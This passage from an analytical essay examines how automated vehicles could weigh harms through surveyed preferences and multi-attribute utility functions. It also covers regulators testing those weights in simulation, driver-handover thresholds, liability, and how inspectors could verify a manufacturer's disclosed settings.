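No task offered a choice between severe and minor harm, because Gros and colleagues expected that participants would always avoid the severe harm and that such tasks would therefore reveal little about the other five attributes. Their decision rule first checks for severe harm instead of trading it off against minor harm. If only one action involves severe injury or death, the vehicle takes the other. If both do or neither does, it compares utilities using the coefficients for that kind of task.

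Gros and colleagues fitted additive utility functions, which only sum coefficients, and did not test interactions between attributes. Several participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less when the victim was a child, which suggests an interaction that an additive function can't represent. The complete decision rule is not additive, because its first stage gives strict priority to avoiding severe harm. That priority comes from a pilot study with ten participants, and no task in the main survey could have tested it.

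The survey therefore doesn't supply a single set of weights. It doesn't show how many minor injuries would be as bad as a severe one, or how to weigh a severe injury against a breach of the law that would prevent it. The two columns of coefficients also don't share a unit. A logit model measures utility relative to the inconsistency of people's answers, so if participants answered one kind of task more erratically, all its coefficients would shrink toward zero. Gros and colleagues compare −1.54 with −1.99 for severe psychological harm, but the difference could reflect how consistently participants answered rather than what they valued.

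A real vehicle would face an additional problem, because every manoeuvre carries some risk of severe injury. Gros and colleagues suggest predefined thresholds for the probability and severity of harm to decide when a situation is critical. Those thresholds would largely determine how the vehicle trades safety against everything else, but the participants said nothing about where to set them.

There is some evidence for using different weights in different situations. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate how relevant various attributes were in traffic scenarios. Ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the vehicle differed significantly between life-or-death and ordinary scenarios. Part of this difference may again be due to ranges, since physical harm ranges more widely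 when someone could die. A single utility function would handle that part without changing its constants.

Even a perfect estimate from the December 2025 survey couldn't be used directly in the multi-attribute model. Every outcome in the survey was certain, so we can't use the answers to estimate the interaction constant $K$ or how much risk a person would accept. The survey also left out delay, comfort, and harm to the vehicle's occupants, which several participants wanted included. Without occupant harm, the survey results can't settle the conflict between passengers and the public.

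The doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) presents the fitted function as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. It also reports experiments with text, images and 3D video, in which more immersive formats encouraged people to reason from outcomes. The December 2025 survey used only text, so its coefficients for legality and responsibility might have been smaller if participants had watched the same events on video, though this is speculation.

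### Asking experts about policy

In *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked 19 experts, instead of the public, to weigh 13 harms and eight benefits of road transport, from deaths and lost jobs to economic growth and accountability. Of the four policies the experts then judged, regulating automated vehicles under fleet ownership ranked highest. The other three were keeping the present system, introducing automated vehicles without regulation, and regulating them under private ownership.

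Most of the experts had similar views of the relative importance of the 21 impacts. However, they saw the results of the first survey before answering a second one, which may explain some of the agreement in their later assessments. Agreement about policies also doesn't determine how vehicles should drive. An expert can consider road deaths far more important than lost jobs without having a view on whether a taxi should accept a slightly higher risk to its passenger to give a cyclist more room.

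Experts and the public could contribute to the same model. Cecchini and colleagues note that some researchers advocate combining laypeople's moral intuitions with expert judgement. Someone must still decide what happens when the two conflict.

### Adding up people's utilities

Suppose an analyst has interviewed every stakeholder separately and has a utility function for each. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that two requirements leave only one way to combine them. The group's preferences between lotteries must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility is then a weighted sum,

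$$W=a_1u_1+a_2u_2+\dots+a_nu_n,$$

apart from a constant that affects no choice.

Because the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and the axioms require the group's expected utility to be halfway as well. The same holds for any other mixture, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities has this property. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, the weights can't all be zero or negative.

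Harsanyi's formula doesn't account for how utility is distributed among people. In 1975, Keeney and Craig Kirkwood proposed an alternative in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*. They treated each person's utility as an attribute of the group's decision and imposed independence conditions like those for ordinary attributes. This gives the same multiplicative formula, $1+KW=\prod(1+Kk_iu_i)$, but $u_i$ is now a person's overall utility and $k_i$ is that person's scaling constant.

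An example with a passenger and a cyclist ahead shows the difference. Suppose passing closely is best for the passenger and worst for the cyclist, waiting behind is the reverse, and a slow pass with more room gives each a utility of 0.5. The weighted sum below uses coefficients of 0.5. The multiplicative function uses scaling constants of 0.4, so $K=1.25$ and $W=0.4u_1+0.4u_2+0.2u_1u_2$.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Weighted sum | Multiplicative |
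|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pass slowly with more room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The weighted sum ranks all three equally, while the multiplicative function favours the compromise. A negative $K$ would favour the unequal results.

When chance is involved, the preference for equality can conflict with what both people prefer. Suppose the vehicle can toss a coin between slightly improved versions of passing closely and waiting, in which the loser gets 0.05 instead of 0. Each person then has an expected utility of 0.525, so both prefer the coin toss to the compromise. But the multiplicative function ranks the compromise higher, at 0.45 against 0.43 for the coin toss. A defender of Harsanyi would ask whom this benefits. The best answer is that the compromise is fairer ex post, since one person does badly however the coin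 lands.

### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Both formulas depend on numbers that no interview can provide. The passenger's scale runs from no delay to a minute behind a bicycle, and the cyclist's from a calm ride to a frightening pass. Coefficients of 0.5 give equal importance to that minute and the fright. If the cyclist's range matters ten times as much as the passenger's, the coefficients should be 1/11 for the passenger and 10/11 for the cyclist. The weighted sum is then 0.91 for waiting behind, 0.50 for the compromise and 0.09 for the close pass.

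Observing the two people's choices can't determine which ratio is right, because multiplying all of the cyclist's utilities by ten changes none of her choices. Someone has to compare the two people's interests from outside, and this comparison is a moral judgement.

This judgement is implicit in the usual conventions. Dubljevic and colleagues let each expert rate importance on any scale, then rescaled each person's weights to total 100. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by writing larger numbers, but it gives the same total influence to a person who hardly cares and a person whose life is at stake. A pooled survey similarly gives a student who cycles through traffic every day the same influence as one who takes the train. Asking people to report how much they care wouldn't solve the problem, since a manufacturer or a passenger who expected to be outvoted could exaggerate.

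Even if the analyst settles the comparison, a weighted sum of multiplicative utility functions is generally not multiplicative. The earlier official, with scaling constants of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, wanted the taxi to brake to keep the injuries from coinciding, while someone with constants of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 wanted it to overtake. Averaging their utility functions slightly favours overtaking, but giving the official's function a fifth more weight reverses the result. Averaging their scaling constants instead gives 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. These sum to 1, so the actions tie as if neither person cared whether injuries coincide, and a regulator who saw only the averaged constants could not tell that the two had disagreed.

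### Whether preferences can show what is right

Better surveys and aggregation would still only describe what people want. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that facts about human preferences alone don't imply what a machine ought to do. The fact that few people are honest, for example, doesn't make dishonesty ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed preferences would close this gap, but they reject that premise because people have widely practised and condoned slavery and racism.

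The argument that preferences alone can't justify ethical decisions has been applied to a study that inferred utilities from Moral Machine answers. If people in some culture placed less value on members of a minority, a vehicle built on their answers would give those members less weight. Leaving race out of the scenarios avoids that result, but the decision to leave it out is an ethical one that the data can't justify. Combining many people's preferences doesn't solve this problem, because the combination is still a fact about preferences.

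The Dutch survey has a milder version of the same problem. Participants often called it ethically problematic to favour younger victims, and only 10% said that age should always count. Yet their choices produced coefficients that penalise harm to a child more than harm to someone over 80. An engineer who used those coefficients would be following the participants' quick choices rather than their stated principles. Gros and colleagues also removed social status to simplify the survey, though some participants asked for it. If they had kept it, the model might have given a cashier's injury less weight than a lawyer's.

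The most promising reply is that people who must live with a rule, and who reasonably disagree about ethics, are entitled to a say in making it, even if popular preferences are wrong. This is an ethical premise, so the argument no longer derives an "ought" from facts alone. A vehicle's weights might have authority over people who disagree with them, just as a speed limit can have authority over drivers who think it mistaken. Gros and colleagues make a similar comparison with democracies, which function despite lasting disagreement about values. They propose repeated rounds of public feedback on the vehicle's behaviour, with legal oversight.

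This reply also raises the standard a survey has to meet. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports an objection by Etienne and colleagues that the Moral Machine doesn't represent the general view of society, even though it collected 40 million decisions. A sample of 89 people recruited through campus posters represents society even less. Survey participants also don't have to hear from the people their answers would put at risk, whereas legislators sometimes do.

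The democratic argument for consulting the public also supports legal limits on the weights that the public may choose. Where most voters drive and few cycle, an accurate average of everyone's preferences could assign a low scaling constant to outside safety, and the cyclists would bear the risk. Democracies protect minorities from such results with rights that a majority can't vote away.

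## Testing the settings in simulation, and what the model makes transparent

If the law is to limit the weights that people may choose, someone has to find out which weights make a vehicle dangerous. Caballero and colleagues propose doing this in simulation. A regulator would run a simulated vehicle with one set of weights, count the injuries and deaths, and repeat the run with another set.

### The regulator's experiment

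The example published by Jamson and colleagues has three objectives, which are safety inside the vehicle, safety outside it, and trip duration. The regulator limits injuries and deaths over a fixed distance. The average number of injuries plus two standard deviations must not exceed 1.4, and the same figure for deaths must not exceed 0.25. People inside and outside the vehicle count equally towards both limits.

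The table gives the results. The outside weights follow from the other two, because the three weights sum to 1.

| Inside safety | Trip duration | Outside safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Within the limits |
| 0.1 | 0.2 or more | 0.7 or less | Over the limits |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Over the limits |

The regulator adopts the weights in the first row as an industry standard. In the last row, a manufacturer moves weight from outside safety to inside safety, hoping to sell more vehicles by protecting passengers better.

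Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe the same experiment in Spanish, but give the standard as 0.1 for inside safety, 0.1 for outside safety and 0.8 for trip duration. This must be a mistake, because they also report that trip-duration weights of 0.2 or more fail, and a manufacturer couldn't shift 0.6 from outside safety to inside safety if outside safety had a weight of only 0.1.

The manufacturer's settings give speed more priority, even though they leave the trip-duration weight at 0.1. The outside weight is eight times the trip-duration weight under the standard but only twice as large under the manufacturer's settings, so the vehicle will accept four times as much risk to a cyclist to save the same amount of time. This probably explains much of the rise in casualties.

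The regulator wanted to treat everyone equally, yet its standard gives safety outside the vehicle eight times the weight of safety inside. A wider range of possible harm outside the vehicle could justify some of that difference. Inside safety also has the same weight as trip duration, so if these are scaling constants, the worst harm to passengers that the analyst considered counts as being as bad as the longest trip. If that worst harm is death, few passengers would agree that the two are equally bad. The settings may still pass because hard braking for a cyclist also prevents some collisions that would injure passengers, but then the passengers' safety depends on how the simulated road happens to work.

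### What the limits measure

Adding two standard deviations to the average makes the test harder to pass when results vary more between runs. Suppose injuries occur independently and one at a time, averaging 0.3 per run. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55, and the total is 1.40, which just passes. Now suppose crashes are half as frequent but always injure two people. The average is still 0.3, but the standard deviation rises to 0.77 and the total to 1.85, which fails.

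The limit thus penalises injuries that occur together, much as a negative interaction constant $K$ does. A regulator who thinks each injury matters equally, regardless of who else is hurt, should limit only the average.

The result also depends on the length of a run, which Jamson and colleagues give only as "X kms". If the regulator made each run 100 times as long and divided the results by 100, the vehicle with single injuries would still average 0.3, but the standard deviation would shrink to 0.055 and the total to 0.41. A manufacturer could then pass comfortably without changing the vehicle, so a rule of this kind has to fix the distance as well as the limits.

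The ratio between the two limits also differs from the ratio of injuries to deaths that they allow. If deaths, like injuries, happen one at a time and independently, the death limit of 0.25 allows an average of about 0.014 deaths per run. The regulator therefore tolerates about 22 injuries for each death, although the injury limit of 1.4 is less than six times the death limit.

Testing every setting is easy with three objectives, because there are only 66 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among them in steps of 0.1. With the eleven objectives in the full tree, there are 184,756, and each needs enough simulation runs to estimate rare deaths. A regulator could search more efficiently or fix most of the weights in advance, but the three-objective example doesn't show that the full tree is tractable.

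It also does not test whether the settings match what anyone wants. In 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reported finding no research on how to measure a utility function's fit with stakeholders' interests. Anecdotally, developers trained a driving policy on a candidate function, watched how it drove, and adjusted the function if they disliked the result. The regulator's limits are more systematic, but they are based on casualty counts and don't measure, for example, whether an official who set the weights would recognise the vehicle's choices as her own. The paper also notes that values and driving culture differ between regions, so weights that pass on one simulated road network may suit another poorly.

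Ríos Insua and Naveiro place simulation at the start of a longer sequence of tests. Developers usually begin with a simple numerical simulator, then move to a more realistic one, a three-dimensional virtual environment that may include human participants, a physical vehicle on a closed site, and finally varied real roads. A set of weights could pass the first stage and fail a later one, because a simple simulator doesn't model pedestrians who hesitate, wave or change their minds.

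### What kind of weights they are

If these three weights are scaling constants, the function is additive, which would be odd because Jamson and colleagues recommend multiplicative functions on the same page. The weights could instead be the coefficients inside the exponential version of the multiplicative formula, which also sum to 1. Neither account of the experiment specifies which they are.

Inside an exponential, the coefficients 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 are compatible with any attitude to risk, so an inspector who sees only these published weights can't tell which attitude a vehicle has. If the risk-aversion number $r$ is 2, $K$ is −0.86 and the vehicle avoids injuring two people together. If $r$ is −2, $K$ is 6.4 and the vehicle favors options in which harms coincide.

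### Liability for a choice of weights

Jamson and colleagues expect responsibility to depend on who sets the weights. A regulator would limit the range of the weights, a manufacturer would sell vehicles with recommended settings, and an operator might be able to adjust them. Operators who change the weights may take on more liability, especially if they go beyond the legal limits. A manufacturer whose settings fail the simulation "could reasonably be deemed liable" after an injury or death.

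A human driver in an emergency reacts within a second and often can't explain the reaction afterwards, whereas a manufacturer chooses the weights months ahead and can test them first. If the manufacturer departs from a published standard and its tests predict more casualties, it can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

But if settings fail in simulation, that shows they cause more harm on average, not that they caused a particular crash. Suppose the standard settings lead to 10 injuries over some distance and the manufacturer's lead to 15. If the manufacturer's settings cause 5 extra injuries and prevent none of the original 10, one injury in three is due to the change. Without other evidence, a court could not find that the settings more likely than not caused a particular victim's injury. On that reasoning, a manufacturer could increase casualties by up to 100% and escape every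 individual claim, which is a reason for a regulator to penalise the settings themselves.

Replaying the crash would be more informative about an individual case. Investigators could load the recorded sensor readings into the same software with the standard weights and check whether it chooses a different action. If the standard vehicle would also have hit the cyclist, the manufacturer's choice of weights made no difference to her. The manufacturer may still be at fault for another reason, such as a sensor that missed her bicycle. A manufacturer that uses the standard weights can also be to blame for a crash.

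### A lane change on a wet or dry road

Ríos Insua and Naveiro summarise another experiment, in which an automated vehicle near a human driver decides whether to change lanes, stay in its lane or make an emergency manoeuvre. The human sees what it does and then accelerates, slows down or changes lanes.

To predict the human's response, the software assumes that the human also maximises expected utility, but with an unknown utility function. It draws a set of weights and a degree of risk aversion at random, calculates what a driver with those preferences would do, and repeats this many times. The share of simulated drivers who choose each response is used as its probability. When the automated vehicle changes lanes, 86% of the simulated drivers slow down and 14% change lanes themselves. When it stays in its lane, they all accelerate.

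The vehicle's own utility function is an exponential of a weighted sum. Its attributes are injuries, deaths and vehicle damage on each side, pedestrian deaths, and the vehicle's own speed. In the reported case, each vehicle carries one person and one pedestrian is at risk.

| Road surface | Vehicle changes lanes | Vehicle stays in lane | Major accident | Minor accident | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
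| Dry | 95% | 5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 68.3% |
| Wet | 5% | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.7% |

Ríos Insua and Naveiro correctly remark that the vehicle is more cautious in the wet and that most interactions end safely. However, roughly one interaction in six on a dry road ends in a "major accident", which here destroys both vehicles and kills people in each. If each action is as risky on a dry road as on a wet one, the table implies a fatal crash in about 17% of lane changes and 1% of decisions to stay.

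Nobody would put such a vehicle on the road, and the experiment was presumably meant to illustrate the method with convenient numbers, but the case is still useful to an inspector. Either the vehicle's utility function gives far too much weight to speed, or its predictions greatly underestimate the danger of lane changes. The vehicle's behaviour looks the same in both cases.

The predictions also contain ethical assumptions. Because the simulated human is selfish, the software predicts that other drivers will be less considerate than the vehicle is built to be. If real drivers give way more often than predicted, the vehicle will be more cautious than one would expect from its weights. An inspector therefore needs to examine both the vehicle's utility function and the one the software assigns to everyone else.

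### Handing control to a distracted driver

Some of a vehicle's most important settings are outside the utility function. In the driving-mode simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues, an alert driver takes one time step to respond to a request to take over, and a distracted driver takes three. The vehicle can't observe the driver's attention directly, so it estimates attention from blinking.

When the software predicts a dangerous stretch of road, it compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving over the next five cells. If manual driving scores higher, the vehicle's response depends on the probability that the driver is distracted. The vehicle hands over control if that probability is below 50%, hands over control with a warning if it is between 50% and 90%, and keeps control and raises an alarm if it is above 90%. After a handover, the vehicle takes back control after ten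 cells, or sooner if the probability of distraction passes 75%.

Ríos Insua and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a 1,000-cell road. In every crash, a distracted driver was in control, and they attribute the accidents to human error rather than the self-driving features.

This places too little blame on the software, which gave those drivers control. The paper's own next experiment supports the criticism. It made the vehicle slower to raise a road alarm and had it take control back once the probability of distraction passed 50% instead of 75%. Skids and crashes fell substantially and the average utility of a trip rose, even though the drivers were no more attentive than before.

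The utilities can also lead the vehicle to hand control to the driver for a reason that has little to do with safety. An alert driver can go faster than the automated system, so each clear cell is worth 0.5 with the driver in control, compared with at most 0.4 in automated mode. Over four clear cells and one puddle, a driver who sees the puddle and slows down scores 2.1, and the automated system scores 1.9. The puddle triggers the comparison, but the driver scores higher because of the faster speed on the clear cells.

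Ríos Insua and colleagues call the choice between handing over and keeping control a "fundamental dilemma" of vehicles that sometimes need a human driver. If the vehicle hands over to someone who isn't paying attention, that person bears the consequences of their distraction. If it keeps control outside the conditions it was designed for, a machine makes a life-or-death decision for which the manufacturer may be liable. They propose making the choice by expected utility and leave the question of liability to philosophy.

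Expected utility gives a surprising answer. As the number of puddles in the simulation increased, the average utility of a trip fell and then rose again. On moderately dangerous roads, the vehicle asked for help more often and so handed control to distracted drivers more often. On very dangerous roads, it predicted that the driver would do badly, so it kept control.

The thresholds matter most for transparency. Changing them greatly reduced the number of crashes while the utilities stayed the same, so an inspector who compared only the utility functions would have found no difference between the two vehicles. Ríos Insua and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are highly influential and help determine how much risk the vehicle accepts. They set the thresholds by hand and suggest that future work could optimise them.

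### What an inspector can read

Jamson and colleagues claim that the framework makes decisions taken "during the design" of a vehicle transparent. Ríos Insua and Naveiro add that maximising expected utility makes decisions reproducible. Both claims are narrower and easier to defend than the claim that anyone can understand why the vehicle acted as it did.

Ríos Insua and Naveiro mention PilotNet, a neural network that goes directly from camera images to steering. It must trade safety against progress somehow, but nobody can inspect the network and find a number that sets the rate. In the multi-attribute model, an inspector with access to the software can find that rate by querying the utility function. Eleven queries, one for each attribute in the full tree, recover all the scaling constants and therefore $K$.

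The table lists what an inspector can learn from the settings and what they would have to find elsewhere.

| Readable in the settings | Not readable there |
|---|---|
| Which harms count, and on what scale | Whether the sensors detect the people who might suffer them |
| The curve for each attribute | Which real outcomes its two ends stand for, unless the manufacturer states the range |
| The scaling constants and $K$ | The probabilities that multiply the utilities |
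| How the software ranks the actions it compares | Actions that the path planner never proposes |
| Any hard constraints | The thresholds for alarms and handovers |

Perception can fail without the failure showing in the left-hand column. Ríos Insua and Naveiro demonstrate this with a handwritten-digit network that reads a 2 as a 7 after a deliberate change too small to mislead a person. They compare this to tampering with a stop sign so that a vehicle reads it as a give-way sign. The vehicle would then drive into the junction even though its utility weights were correct.

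The inspector also has to check that the utility function determines how the vehicle behaves. In the driving-mode study, for example, a separate planner supplied the path. A manufacturer could publish a careful set of ethical weights for a module that has little effect on that behavior.

### Recovering the weights from behaviour

An inspector without access to the software would have to infer the weights from how the vehicle drives. This is possible in principle, because every choice rules some weights out.

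Suppose that overtaking a cyclist improves the trip-duration score by 0.02 and adds a probability $p$ of the worst outside harm, with no change in the risk inside. With an additive function, the vehicle overtakes if

$$0.02\,k_T > p\,k_O,$$

where $k_T$ and $k_O$ are the scaling constants for trip duration and outside safety. With the regulator's standard of 0.1 and 0.8, it overtakes when $p$ is below 0.0025. With the manufacturer's 0.1 and 0.2, it overtakes when $p$ is below 0.01. An inspector can therefore present both vehicles with a simulated scene in which $p$ is 0.005. The first waits and the second overtakes, and further scenes can narrow down the ratio of the two constants as far as the inspector likes.

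*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) found a similar sudden switch in an overtaking scenario where paths were evaluated on regulatory compliance, efficiency and comfort. Small changes in the priority of each person's reasons could change which path ranked first. An inspector can use such a switch to locate a ratio between weights precisely. But the vehicle behaves the same way for all weights between two switches, so its behaviour can't show which of them it uses. If the weights are near a switch, a slight software update could change how a whole fleet overtakes.

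A more serious weakness of the method is that the inequality contains the product of $p$ and $k_O$, where $p$ is the vehicle's own estimate, not the true probability. If the software underestimates the risk to cyclists by a factor of four, a vehicle with the standard outside weight of 0.8 overtakes in the same scenes as an accurate vehicle with a weight of 0.2, so an observer cannot tell the two apart by watching them.

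A manufacturer could publish the standard weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, where the first is for harm inside the vehicle and the last is for harm outside it, but then multiply every predicted harm inside by seven and divide every predicted harm outside by four. The vehicle would drive as if its weights were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the settings that failed the regulator's test. With a straight-line curve and the same weight, the manufacturer could also make each outside injury count a quarter as much by raising the worst level on the outside scale from three injuries to twelve.

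This could also happen unintentionally. A detector that recognises cyclists less reliably at night makes the vehicle underestimate the danger to them, which has much the same effect as giving their safety a lower weight after dark.

The remedy is to check the predictions against what happens. If a fleet makes 10,000 close passes, each with a predicted one-in-a-thousand risk of contact, it should touch about ten cyclists. If it touches forty, the predictions are too low by about a factor of four, and chance is not a credible explanation. This check works for minor contact, but deaths are too rare. At a predicted risk of 4 deaths per 100 million passes, the fleet would need 250 million passes to reach ten expected deaths, and the check would come too late to prevent them. Inspectors would have to rely instead on near misses and on how the severity of injuries relates to speed.

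### Explaining a single decision

If the cyclist complains, she may want to know why the vehicle overtook her, and an additive function gives a simple answer. With the standard weights and an estimated risk of 0.001, the time saved added 0.0020 to the utility and the risk to her subtracted 0.0008, so overtaking had the higher utility by 0.0012. She may object that the risk was larger than 0.001, or that nobody should have traded her safety for time at that rate. Different people should answer these two objections.

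Decisions are harder to explain when the attributes interact. For the transport official with constants of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, injuring the passenger lowers utility by 0.275 if nobody else is hurt and by 0.438 if someone outside is hurt too. If a manoeuvre risks injuring both people together, the passenger's injury has no single contribution to the decision. The software can still report the utility and probability of each complete outcome, which is accurate but harder to understand.

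The multiplicative functions that the group prefers are therefore less transparent than additive ones. That may be acceptable, since an additive function would clearly describe preferences that the official doesn't have. But a manufacturer that wants both an interaction and a readable explanation would do better to limit the interaction to two attributes than to spread it over eleven.

### What a disclosure rule would have to cover

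Jamson and colleagues suggest that a regulator could write acceptable weights into law or recommend them as an industry standard. *Case study 3*, from TAS-S, a British research project on the security of autonomous systems, reports that engineering standards for automated vehicles existed or were in development, but none covered how the control system makes decisions. An international committee on road traffic safety set out to fill that gap with ISO 39003, which gives guidance on ethical considerations. Such guidance can list what a manufacturer should consider without requiring it to publish any scaling constants.

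*An ethical evaluation framework*, from AITHENA, a European project on AI in connected and automated vehicles, takes a similar approach, with a checklist meant to help developers and regulators put fairness, accountability, privacy and transparency into practice. It also includes the concerns of pedestrians and cyclists. An inspector can use a checklist to establish that a company considered how its vehicles treat cyclists, but needs numbers to establish how the vehicles actually treat them.

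A rule that required manufacturers to disclose only the weights would be close to useless, and might do harm by suggesting that someone had checked the vehicle. The manufacturer would also have to disclose the range of each attribute, the utility curves, the kind of weights and any risk-aversion number, the hard constraints, and the thresholds for alarms and handovers. Inspectors would need recorded predictions to compare with results, and a way to run the complete software in scenes they choose. Some of those scenes should stay secret, because a manufacturer that knew them all could tune the vehicle to pass.

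Much of this is commercially sensitive, and a company may reasonably object to publishing its prediction model. The utility function is more suitable for publication because it is short, competitors would gain little from it, and it records how much risk the company has decided other people should bear. A regulator could examine the rest in confidence. It would have to repeat the examination after each update, since new prediction software can change how a vehicle behaves around cyclists even if the published weights stay the same.
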